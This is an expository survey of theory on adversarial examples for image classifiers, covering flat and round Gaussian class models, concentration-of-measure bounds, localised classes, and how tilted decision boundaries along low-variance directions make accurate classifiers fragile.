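# Flat, Gaussian-like models of image classes in the study of adversarial examples

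## Images, small perturbations and the flat Gaussian model of a class

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. It is usually a photograph, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that an otherwise accurate neural network mislabels. Christian Szegedy and co-workers introduced the term in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks still fall far short of human vision.

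Theories of why this happens need to describe where each class of images, such as cats or dogs, lies among all possible images, and how much empty space separates the classes. Nobody knows this exactly, so theorists substitute a simple shape, very often a Gaussian (the bell curve extended to many dimensions), and prove results about that shape. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that researchers rarely check such assumptions against real data.

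### Images as points, and the size of a change

A digital image is a list of numbers, and those numbers are the coordinates of a point. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger classifiers, is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

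The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make, and it is usually measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any one coordinate. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the old point and the new one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, about 0.031 per coordinate, or eight steps on the 255-step pixel scale. An attacker who changes all 3,072 coordinates by this amount moves the image an ℓ2 distance of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also allow changing one coordinate from 0 to 1, which is more than thirty times the ℓ∞ budget.

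The same 8/255 change on a 224 × 224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 12.2, so an ℓ2 length is hard to interpret without the image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore divide the squared length by the number of coordinates, which gives the mean squared error per coordinate. For scale, two images of random noise at CIFAR-10 size are typically about 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance. Neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ size reliably reflects how different two images look to people. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a change of ε to one corner pixel and a change of ε to every pixel have the same ℓ∞ size, though they look very different.

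Writers also differ on what "wrong" means. Some count any change in the predicted label as an error. Others compare the prediction with the true label of the altered image or of the original. These definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter what the picture shows.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacked images so that it learns to resist such attacks.

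### The shape of a class

The class distribution is the probability distribution from which the images of one class come. Its centre is the mean image. The covariance matrix describes the distribution's spread, that is, how much each coordinate varies and how closely each pair varies together.

A two-pixel example shows why the spread matters. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so suppose that two neighbours each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.98. Their covariance matrix has 0.04 on its diagonal and 0.0392 off it. On a scatter plot, the images form a long, thin cloud. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes of this cloud, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix; the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. The standard deviation is 0.28 along the axis where both pixels brighten together and 0.028 along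 the axis where one brightens as the other darkens.

The second axis is a flat direction, one along which natural images hardly vary. Raising one pixel by 0.05 and lowering the other by 0.05 moves the image 0.07, which is two and a half standard deviations along the flat axis. Raising both by 0.05 moves it just as far, but only a quarter of a standard deviation along the wide axis. An attacker limited only by the size of the change could make either one. Relative to the class, the brightening is ordinary variation, while the change in contrast moves an average image to the edge of the class.

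The participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, gives an effective number of dimensions. It is 1.02 for the cigar and would be 2 for a round cloud in the same plane. Salvatore and colleagues estimate it at roughly 10 for the image classes of CIFAR-10, out of a possible 3,072.

### Three models of a class

The round Gaussian model gives a class the same variance in every direction. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) choose the label y to be +1 or −1 with equal probability, then draw the image from a Gaussian centred on yθ with variance σ² in every direction. The model is appealing because its Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible when the class distributions are known exactly, can be written down. It assigns an image to the nearer of the two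 means, so its boundary is flat and lies halfway between them. Its clean accuracy is Φ(‖θ‖/σ), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε, its accuracy is Φ((‖θ‖ − ε)/σ). According to *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), no classifier can beat this rule as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means. Beyond that point the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, and no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer.

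In the flat Gaussian model, also called a flat ellipsoid, each class is a Gaussian with a few wide directions and very many flat ones. With means at +μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier is still linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance along each principal axis, so flat directions receive large weights. If the two-pixel classes have means at ±0.3 along the brightness axis and ±0.03 along the contrast axis, the weights are 3.8 for brightness and 37.5 for contrast, although the class means differ ten times more in brightness. Clean accuracy is about 93%, and adversarial perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.05 can reduce it to about 60%.

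Here the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, some linear classifier is still the best possible against an attacker, whether the budget is in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. For ℓ2, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives its weights as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the budget. A direction whose variance is much smaller than τ gets about the weight it would have if its variance were τ. In the two-pixel case, a budget of 0.05 makes τ about 0.0126. The weights become 3.3 and 2.2, clean accuracy drops to about 87%, and robust accuracy rises from 60% to about 82%.

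If the classes have different covariances, the boundary curves, but the optimal rule is still simple. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes it as a nearest-ellipsoid classifier. The classifier measures the distance from the image to each class mean in units of that class's spread, corrects for the shape of the ellipsoid and for how common the class is, and picks the class with the smallest result.

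A mixture of flat Gaussians (technically a mixture of factor analysers) models a class as several clouds instead of one. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, assume that the images of a class lie near a curved surface of low dimension, and they cover that surface with small flat Gaussians. Each Gaussian has covariance AAᵀ + σ²I, where the matrix A holds the few directions that run along the surface and σ² is a small variance in every direction, including off the surface. A full covariance matrix for one CIFAR-10 class has about 4.7 million distinct entries, whereas each A has only a few columns of 3,072 numbers.

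The best classifier no longer has a one-line formula, but a computer can still evaluate it by computing the image's probability density under each class and choosing the class with the larger density. Generative adversarial networks produce sharper pictures, but there is no practical way to compute their density. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) uses the mixture on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for the same two reasons: the samples look realistic, and the likelihood is computable.

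In all these models the best classifier can be computed, so a theorist can tell whether an adversarial example reflects a fault in a trained network or a limit on every classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also call simplicity a strength, because their main result is a lower bound on the training data that robustness requires. If two round Gaussians already require that much data, so does any richer model that can reproduce them. This argument works only for lower bounds. A favourable result about two Gaussians need not hold for photographs, and Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real image classification is very different from a pair of Gaussians with equal covariance.

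### The claim that flat models fit every image dataset

In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) objected that results others had proved for concentric spheres, round Gaussians and binary data are not guaranteed to extend to natural images. They argued that accuracy and robustness need not conflict for images of birds and bicycles, because people reliably tell them apart. By contrast, they claimed that "our flat ellipsoid model is valid on all natural image datasets", citing their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They added that the model becomes more valid as resolution increases, because flat directions then make up a larger share of the total, and suggested that this partly explains why classifiers for ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger, are harder to defend.

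Much depends on what "valid" means. PCA will fit an ellipsoid to any cloud of points, even a curved or clumped one, so the ellipsoid alone implies little about the shape of the class. The substantive claims concern the flat axes and what follows from them. Tanay and colleagues conclude only that flat directions are sufficient for vulnerable classifiers to exist. This is much weaker than saying that image classes are Gaussian, or that trained networks fail because of flat directions. Two years earlier, Tanay and Griffin had called their own drawing of the idea "a severe oversimplification", though a useful one.

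The remark about resolution also conflates the fit of the model with the fragility of the classifier. Tanay and Griffin had themselves enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplies the number of coordinates by more than fifty, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers made errors on 2.7% of the digits. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and the altered digits looked equally distorted. Apart from some light noise that the researchers added, interpolation contributes little except flat directions, so a dataset can become much flatter without its classifier becoming easier to fool.

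### Three ways for a model to be good enough

A model may match the mean and covariance of the data, match the finer structure of the distribution that these leave out, or lead to the right conclusion about robustness. These are separate achievements, but evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

A fitted Gaussian misses finer structure such as curvature, heavy tails and clusters. If the images of a class lie on a ring, the Gaussian is densest at the empty centre, and it has two wide directions although each short stretch of the ring has only one. If a class has heavy tails, more of its images lie far from the mean than under a Gaussian. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which only the clusters distinguish two classes. One class has three quarters of its points around −0.5 on a line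 and a quarter around 1.5. The other is its mirror image, with three quarters around 0.5 and a quarter around −1.5. Both have mean 0 and variance 0.8, so the Gaussians fitted to them are identical and a classifier based on those Gaussians can only guess. A classifier that switches its answer at −1, 0 and 1 is right about 98% of the time, and about 94% of the time against an attacker who can move each point by 0.1.

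A single Gaussian per class matches the spread of CIFAR-10 but misses finer structure that networks use to tell the classes apart. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, fitted one Gaussian to each CIFAR-10 class, drew artificial images from the ten Gaussians, and trained a standard network on them. For about the first 50 training steps, this network did as well on real images as an identical network trained on real images, but then it fell behind. When the artificial images came instead from a diffusion model, which captures far more than mean and covariance, the two networks performed similarly for about 2,000 steps.

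A conclusion about robustness may still hold when the Gaussian model describes a class poorly, if its proof doesn't use the information the model leaves out. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 4% of any distribution lies more than five standard deviations from its mean along a given direction. For a Gaussian, the share is below one in a million. An argument that only needs few images to lie far out along an axis therefore also holds for curved and clumpy classes, but with weaker bounds. Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting argument, in which a classifier becomes fragile by responding strongly to a flat direction, is of this kind. Tanay and colleagues tested it on a network that read SVHN house numbers with 92.0% accuracy. Using only the images' principal components, they altered the first layer so that it responded strongly to 32 of the flattest directions. Accuracy stayed at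 92.0%, while the median ℓ2 change needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

Conversely, a Gaussian can match the spread of a class exactly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about robustness, as in a second model that Schmidt and colleagues studied. Every coordinate of an image is either +1 or −1, and it agrees with the pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ, where τ is a small bias. With 3,072 coordinates and τ = 0.13, the coordinates are independent, each with a mean of ±0.26 and a variance of 0.93, so the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is perfectly round. Under that Gaussian, an attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.26 can move both classes to the same centre and reduce any classifier to guessing. On the binary data, the same attack achieves nothing because rounding every coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1. A simple vote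 over the rounded coordinates then identifies the class almost without error.

The binary model is relevant to MNIST, where most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to networks for MNIST and found that the networks needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values.

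## Theorems for round or evenly spread classes

In 2018 several groups proved that, for certain data distributions, every classifier has adversarial examples, whatever its architecture or training. Their proofs use concentration of measure, the property that nearly all of a distribution lies close to any set containing a substantial fraction of it. Round Gaussians have this property, and so do many other distributions that spread evenly over a high-dimensional space.

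### Why a small set of errors is close to almost everything

Suppose a class is a round Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a classifier gets 1% of it wrong. The distance from a typical image to the error region, the part of the space where the classifier errs, depends on the region's shape.

If the error region is a half-space, the classifier misclassifies every image whose coordinate along one direction exceeds a threshold. For 1% of the Gaussian to lie beyond the threshold, the threshold must be 2.33σ above the mean. Half of all images are at or above the mean in that direction, so a step of at most 2.33σ moves them into the error region. The other 3,071 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image don't affect this distance.

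The classifier could instead err on the 1% of images farthest from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly every image lies about 55σ from the centre (σ times the square root of 3,072), give or take 0.7σ. The outermost 1% begins only about 1.65σ beyond the typical distance, so half the images are within that distance of an error, and this region is easier to reach than the half-space.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974, implies that no region is harder to reach than a half-space of the same probability. If the error region has probability α, then the images within a distance ε of it have probability at least

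Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. For α = 1%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −2.33. A step of 2.33σ therefore reaches at least half the distribution, and a step of 4.65σ reaches at least 99%.

The dimension does not appear in the formula, but it matters because the cloud gets bigger as dimensions are added while the step stays the same length. The step of 2.33σ is small next to the 55σ between an image and the centre, or the 78σ between two typical images. If σ is 0.2 per coordinate, the step has an ℓ2 length of 0.47, about a quarter of the length of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation. Spread evenly over all coordinates, it changes each by about 2/255 of the pixel range.

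Lowering the error rate raises the limit on the distance only slowly. To double the limit from 2.33σ to 4.65σ, the classifier must cut its errors from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million. If the classifier makes no errors on the class, the inequality gives no limit.

### Spheres and other concentrated spaces

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) checks this reasoning against networks trained on a simple dataset. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point came from. Measuring a point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it perfectly.

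After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors near random points of the inner sphere, moving only along the sphere so that the correct answer could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Their theorem limits the average distance to the nearest error to about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n on a unit sphere in n dimensions, where p is the accuracy. The argument about half-spaces carries over because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is nearly Gaussian, with standard deviation σ = 1/√n. At an error rate of one in ten million, which a test of this size could easily miss, the average distance can be at most about 0.23. The network's distance of 0.18 was therefore not far from the best that any classifier with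 that error rate could do.

Gilmer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 60 networks of three architectures, the largest with 29 million parameters. At every error rate they could measure, the distance was close to the theoretical best. On this dataset, the networks were fragile because they made a few errors, not because they had oddly shaped boundaries that better engineering could straighten out.

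The errors were avoidable, though. One of the networks squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid and the researchers could tell exactly when it was perfect. It became perfect when trained on an unlimited supply of points, but when trained on a million points, it made no errors on random tests and still had adversarial examples, because most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. Schmidt and colleagues remark that the task has only one unknown, and they conjecture that the difficulty came from the choice of networks and not from a lack of information in the data.

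Gilmer and colleagues found that the same inequality does not carry over to MNIST. They built a hypothetical error region by cutting off 1% of the digits along one of the directions in which MNIST varies most, and the average digit was 6.59 away from it in ℓ2. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average digit was only 1.3 away from an error. So the error rate and the shape of MNIST cannot by themselves force errors to be as close as 1.3, and something about the network must account for the rest. The researchers thought that a similar theorem might hold for Gaussians with unequal variances if enough directions have large variance.

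Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, removed the dependence on any particular shape. They define a concentration function for a distribution and a way of measuring distance: α(b) is the largest share of the distribution that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of it. Their theorem has two steps:

- If the classifier's error rate exceeds α(b₁), an attacker with budget b₁ can make it err on more than half of all inputs.
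- With a further budget b₂, the attacker can make it err on at least 1 − α(b₂) of them.

To prove the first step, suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than b₁ from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₁) of the distribution would then lie within b₁ of those inputs. The errors make up a larger share than α(b₁), so some error would lie within b₁ of one of those inputs, which contradicts the assumption. The second step applies the same definition to the half of the inputs that the attacker can already reach.

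The result covers spheres, round Gaussians and the unit cube. It also covers every distribution with independent coordinates, if the size of an attack is measured by the number of coordinates changed. For 3,072 independent coordinates and a 1% error rate, the bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that changing 128 coordinates, about 4% of the image, is enough to cause an error on half of all inputs. Independence also rules out a defence that relies on adversarial examples being too hard to find, because according to *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), an attacker can find them in polynomial time unless the error rate is negligible.

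Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent on each other. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of images is concentrated, so their theorem applies to photographs only if it is.

### Classes with bounded density in the unit cube

The results so far apply only to classifiers that make some errors. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result that also covers perfect classifiers. They treat images as points in the unit cube, and assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube and that the density of each class is at most U. Uniform random noise has density 1 everywhere, so U, which must be at least 1, limits how many times denser than noise a class can be.

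The argument goes as follows. Pick a class whose label covers at most half of the cube; with two or more classes there is always one. The rest of the cube then has at least half the volume. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a round Gaussian turns it into uniform noise in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. The cube therefore obeys the Gaussian inequality with σ of about 0.4, and only a sliver of it can be farther than ε from the rest. The class can have at most U times the sliver's volume as probability there. An image from the class is therefore either wrong already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

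1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a misprint in the original statement. They also rewrite it in terms of the mean squared error per coordinate, γ = ε²/n:

1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

With U fixed, the probability tends to 1 as the number of coordinates n grows, however small γ is. For a class that fills the whole cube evenly, U is 1, and an ℓ2 budget of 1 is enough to reach 99.3% of its images. By comparison, the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube is about 55.

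The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. For example, if a classifier splits the cube at the midpoint of one coordinate, an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to 8/255 can flip the label only of points within 8/255 of the split, which make up about 6% of the cube. Changing the other 3,071 coordinates does not help. Shafahi and colleagues note that such sets nearly attain their bound, so a better proof would not strengthen it much.

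The result then depends on whether U stays fixed as images get larger. The conference version of the paper, *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2019), examines this with enlarged MNIST digits, in which a b × b block of identical pixels replaces each original pixel. The paper proves that every classifier is vulnerable at distance ε on the original digits if and only if every classifier is equally vulnerable at distance bε on the enlarged ones. Enlargement also multiplies an image's ℓ2 norm by b, so vulnerability is unchanged relative to that norm. In the formula, U rises exactly as fast as the exponential falls.

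Networks followed this prediction only after adversarial training. Ordinary networks were far easier to fool on the larger digits. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a network doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, much as it had grown with image width for Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

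The paper also compares 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both problems have ten classes and about 3,100 coordinates, but networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The paper's proposed explanation is that CIFAR-10 classes are more varied and so have a lower U. That is plausible, but nobody measured U in this comparison, and the attacks tested particular networks, so the results don't establish a limit for all networks. The paper calls the question in its title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

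### What robustness costs in data and in accuracy

Even where a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data. Schmidt and colleagues studied this with their two round Gaussians, centred on θ and −θ. They set the length of θ to √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so that a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. They let σ be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. This classifier uses the example as its weights, with the sign reversed if the label is −1.

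Learning a robust classifier under an ℓ∞ budget of ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples. If the number of examples falls short of this by more than a logarithmic factor, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy of about one half, the same as always giving one answer.

Suppose the data has 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4.8. Each coordinate of one training example is mostly noise, but over thousands of coordinates the signal adds up faster than the noise, and the one-example classifier is about 99% accurate. If an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.25, accuracy drops to roughly 50%, because most of the classifier's weights are noise and the attacker can exploit every one of them. Averaging five examples cancels enough of the noise to bring robust accuracy above 99%. The gap here is therefore one training image against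 five, and the √d in the theorem makes the gap large only in far higher dimensions or for tasks with larger constants.

The proof of the lower bound uses the uncertainty about θ that remains after a learner has seen the training examples. The learner's best estimate of θ from those examples is a vector z. If an attacker shifts every image of one class by −z and every image of the other by z, the two classes look alike to anyone who has seen only those examples. The shift is within budget if no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value. The same z works for every image and against every learning algorithm, which may be one reason adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

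Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that more data does not always help. In their model, each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 95%, and d weak features. Each weak feature is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is about 3/√d. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η (an ℓ∞ bound) can shift the mean of every weak feature to that of the wrong class. With 3,072 weak features, 2η is about 0.11, a change that barely affects the strong feature, whose two values differ by 2.

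A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can then have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it has seen. The counting is simple:

1. In 5% of unaltered inputs the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, and the weak ones are right.
2. A classifier that errs on only 1% of inputs must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases.
3. After the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones. They look exactly like the cases in step 1, so the classifier again sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and now it is wrong.
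4. It is right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

At 96% clean accuracy, the same counting gives a ceiling of 76% on accuracy under attack, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attacker. The trade-off exists only because the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label. If it always agreed, using it alone would give perfect accuracy on both measures.

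### Replies from human vision and from noise

A theorem about every classifier applies to people too, yet people do not seem to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and colleagues made this point using the task of telling birds from bicycles, which comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). That paper proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that every human judge agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. If people can label all such pictures reliably, an accurate and robust classifier exists, so accuracy and robustness need not trade off on these pictures. In the terms of Tsipras and colleagues, wheels and feathers are strong features that almost always indicate the right class.

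The reply refutes the claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable for all natural images, but it is weaker against the claim that networks will have them. Human judgement also defines the correct labels here, and Brown and colleagues discarded every picture on which the labellers disagreed, so people's high accuracy is partly a result of how the test was made. Tsipras and colleagues add that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from brittle features, and will lose some of it when training removes those features.

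*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports a network that classified attacked bird-or-bicycle pictures with 95% accuracy when allowed to decline to answer on 20% of them. However, the contest's warm-up round used a fixed set of attacks, and the organisers expected some defences to withstand those attacks without being robust to others.

Schmidt and colleagues make a similar objection to a bound that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved for images from smooth generative models. They argue that the bound would apply to human vision as much as to any network, so it cannot explain why the two differ. They also write that the noise σ in their own model may be much smaller for real images, which would make robust learning easier. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, lowering σ from 4.8 to 1 makes a single training image enough for nearly perfect robust accuracy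 at the same budget. A learner might also have prior knowledge that suits real images, as a convolutional network does, whereas their lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most possible values of θ.

### Localised classes

The theorems about spread-out classes are compatible with the robustness of people if image classes are not spread out. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) made this precise by defining distributions that have most of their probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension n, at most C·exp(−an) for some rate a. The paper calls such distributions "concentrated". This report calls them "localised", following Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which is a different property.

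Pal and colleagues first prove that robust classification requires localisation. They scale all images to fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier then has robust error at most δ against ℓ2 changes of size ε, at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a region of volume at most C·exp(−εn). When the classes are equally common, every class must be localised, though a somewhat larger share of its probability may lie outside the region.

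The reason is that the images a classifier handles robustly lie in the core of its region, at least ε from the edge, and in high dimensions the core of any region is tiny. A ball keeps more of its volume than any other shape of the same volume, but even the core of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume. On CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation length of 1.74 is ε = 0.063 after scaling, and the core has less than 10⁻⁸⁶ of the ball's volume. If people, or any other classifier, are robust on balanced classes of photographs, those classes must be at least this localised.

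Localisation also makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. A class that fits into a small volume must have a high density there, so U grows at least as fast as exp(an), and the factor exp(−πnγ) cannot offset this growth once a is slightly larger than πγ. For a change of 8/255 in every coordinate, πγ is about 0.003.

The bound is extremely sensitive to U. For images of CIFAR-10 size and an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, it gives a probability above zero only if U is below about 146,000. A class spread evenly over a smaller cube meets this condition only if it covers at least 99.6% of the range of every coordinate. If it covers 99%, U is about 2.6 × 10¹³ and the lower bound on the probability of adversarial examples is about minus 176 million, which is uninformative. Real classes are not nearly spread out enough, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated localisation rates above 0.6 for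 the classes of three image collections.

A class can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the bound for bounded densities gives no guarantee. For example, a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate is localised in the unit cube, and its peak density in 3,072 dimensions is about 2³⁰⁷², which makes the bound vacuous. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still applies, and it implies that if a classifier makes 1% errors on this class, half the images lie within a distance of 0.47 of an error. Localisation does make it possible for a classifier to make hardly any errors, if the other classes are far enough away.

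Localisation alone is not enough for a robust classifier, because two classes could be localised in the same small region and be impossible to tell apart. The second theorem of Pal and colleagues therefore also requires the classes to be separated. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets (γ here is a probability, not a squared error), then some classifier has robust error at most δ + γ against changes of size ε. It labels every point within ε of a class's set as that class, except where these enlarged sets overlap.

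They illustrate this on the sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved a similar bound. One class occupies a small cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, and its density rises without limit towards P. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The unlimited density makes the bound meaningless for the first class, and a flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes robustly. Only images of the first class near the edge are at risk. Moving the cut outwards protects those too, because in high dimensions almost none of the second class lies near P.

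Neither theorem contradicts the earlier ones, which concern distributions without such dense regions. The theorems also don't provide a way to build the robust classifier, because the sufficient condition refers to sets that a learner would have to discover from training images. Pal and colleagues note that finding a robust classifier may be computationally hard even when one exists.

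## Theorems for flat Gaussian classes

A flat Gaussian class is localised because it varies so little along its flat directions that it occupies almost no volume. Localisation means a robust classifier can exist, but the most accurate classifier may still be fragile, and training may not find the robust one. For flat Gaussians, the outcome depends mainly on whether the class means differ along the flat directions and whether both classes are flat along the same directions.

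### One wide direction and one flat direction

Suppose an image has only two coordinates, A and B. Both classes are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 along A and 0.01 along B. Their means are at +1 and −1 on A and at 0 on B, so B contains no information about the class.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. With weights (1, 0), the classifier uses only A and classifies Φ(1), or 84.1%, of images correctly. Each class mean is at a distance of 1 from its boundary.

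Changing the weights to (1, 10) hardly affects ordinary images. Ten times B is only about 0.1, so the standard deviation of the total rises from 1 to 1.005, and accuracy is 84.0%. The two classifiers disagree on about 2% of images. But the distance from a class mean to the boundary, which is the total at that mean divided by the length of the weight vector, is now 1/√101, or about 0.1. An attacker can therefore fool the classifier on an average image by shifting B by 0.1. That is ten standard deviations of B, so B never varies that much in natural images, and testing on them doesn't reveal the weakness. If B varied as much as A, the same weights would cut accuracy to 54%, which testing would reveal.

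Suppose the class means on B are instead +0.05 and −0.05. The gap of 0.1 is much smaller than the gap of 2 on A, but it is ten standard deviations wide, so B is now by far the better guide to the class. The most accurate weights, Σ⁻¹μ, become (1, 500), and a classifier with these weights mislabels about one image in six million. A shift of 0.052 is enough to move a class mean to the decision boundary.

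| Class means on B | Weights | Clean accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary | Accuracy against shifts of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 1 | 82% |
| both 0 | (1, 10) | 84.0% | 0.10 | 50% |
| ±0.05 | (1, 500) | almost 100% | 0.052 | almost 0% |
| ±0.05 | (1, 0.58) | 84.8% | 0.89 | 82% |

When B is uninformative, the weights (1, 10) are worse than (1, 0) on every measure. When B is informative, no classifier can have both the accuracy of (1, 500) and good robustness to shifts of 0.1. The last row shows the best possible defence against such shifts, which follows from Kumano's formula and makes almost no use of B.

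### Tilting a boundary along a flat direction

Tanay and Griffin worked out how much a classifier can tilt before ordinary images reveal it. They measure tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class means. The weights (1, 10) with uninformative B have a tilt of 84°. For Gaussian data centred on the boundary, with variance v along the original direction and v_z along the flat one, tilting from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the label of a share

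(1/π) · [arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁)]

of the data. If v is 1 and v_z is one millionth, tilting from 9° to 81° relabels only 0.2% of points. If v_z is exactly zero, no label changes at any tilt short of 90°, and the distance to the boundary can be as small as one likes.

If the flat direction has a small but nonzero variance, its standard deviation roughly determines how fragile a classifier can be before its test accuracy suffers. In the two-coordinate example, the weights (1, 100) put the boundary 0.01 from each class mean, which is one standard deviation of B, and accuracy drops to 76%.

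Tanay and Griffin accept only as much tilt as a classifier needs to reach its accuracy, and they consider any further tilt a defect. By this standard, (1, 500) is the right choice when B is informative and only clean accuracy matters, but the tilt of (1, 10) is a defect when B is uninformative.

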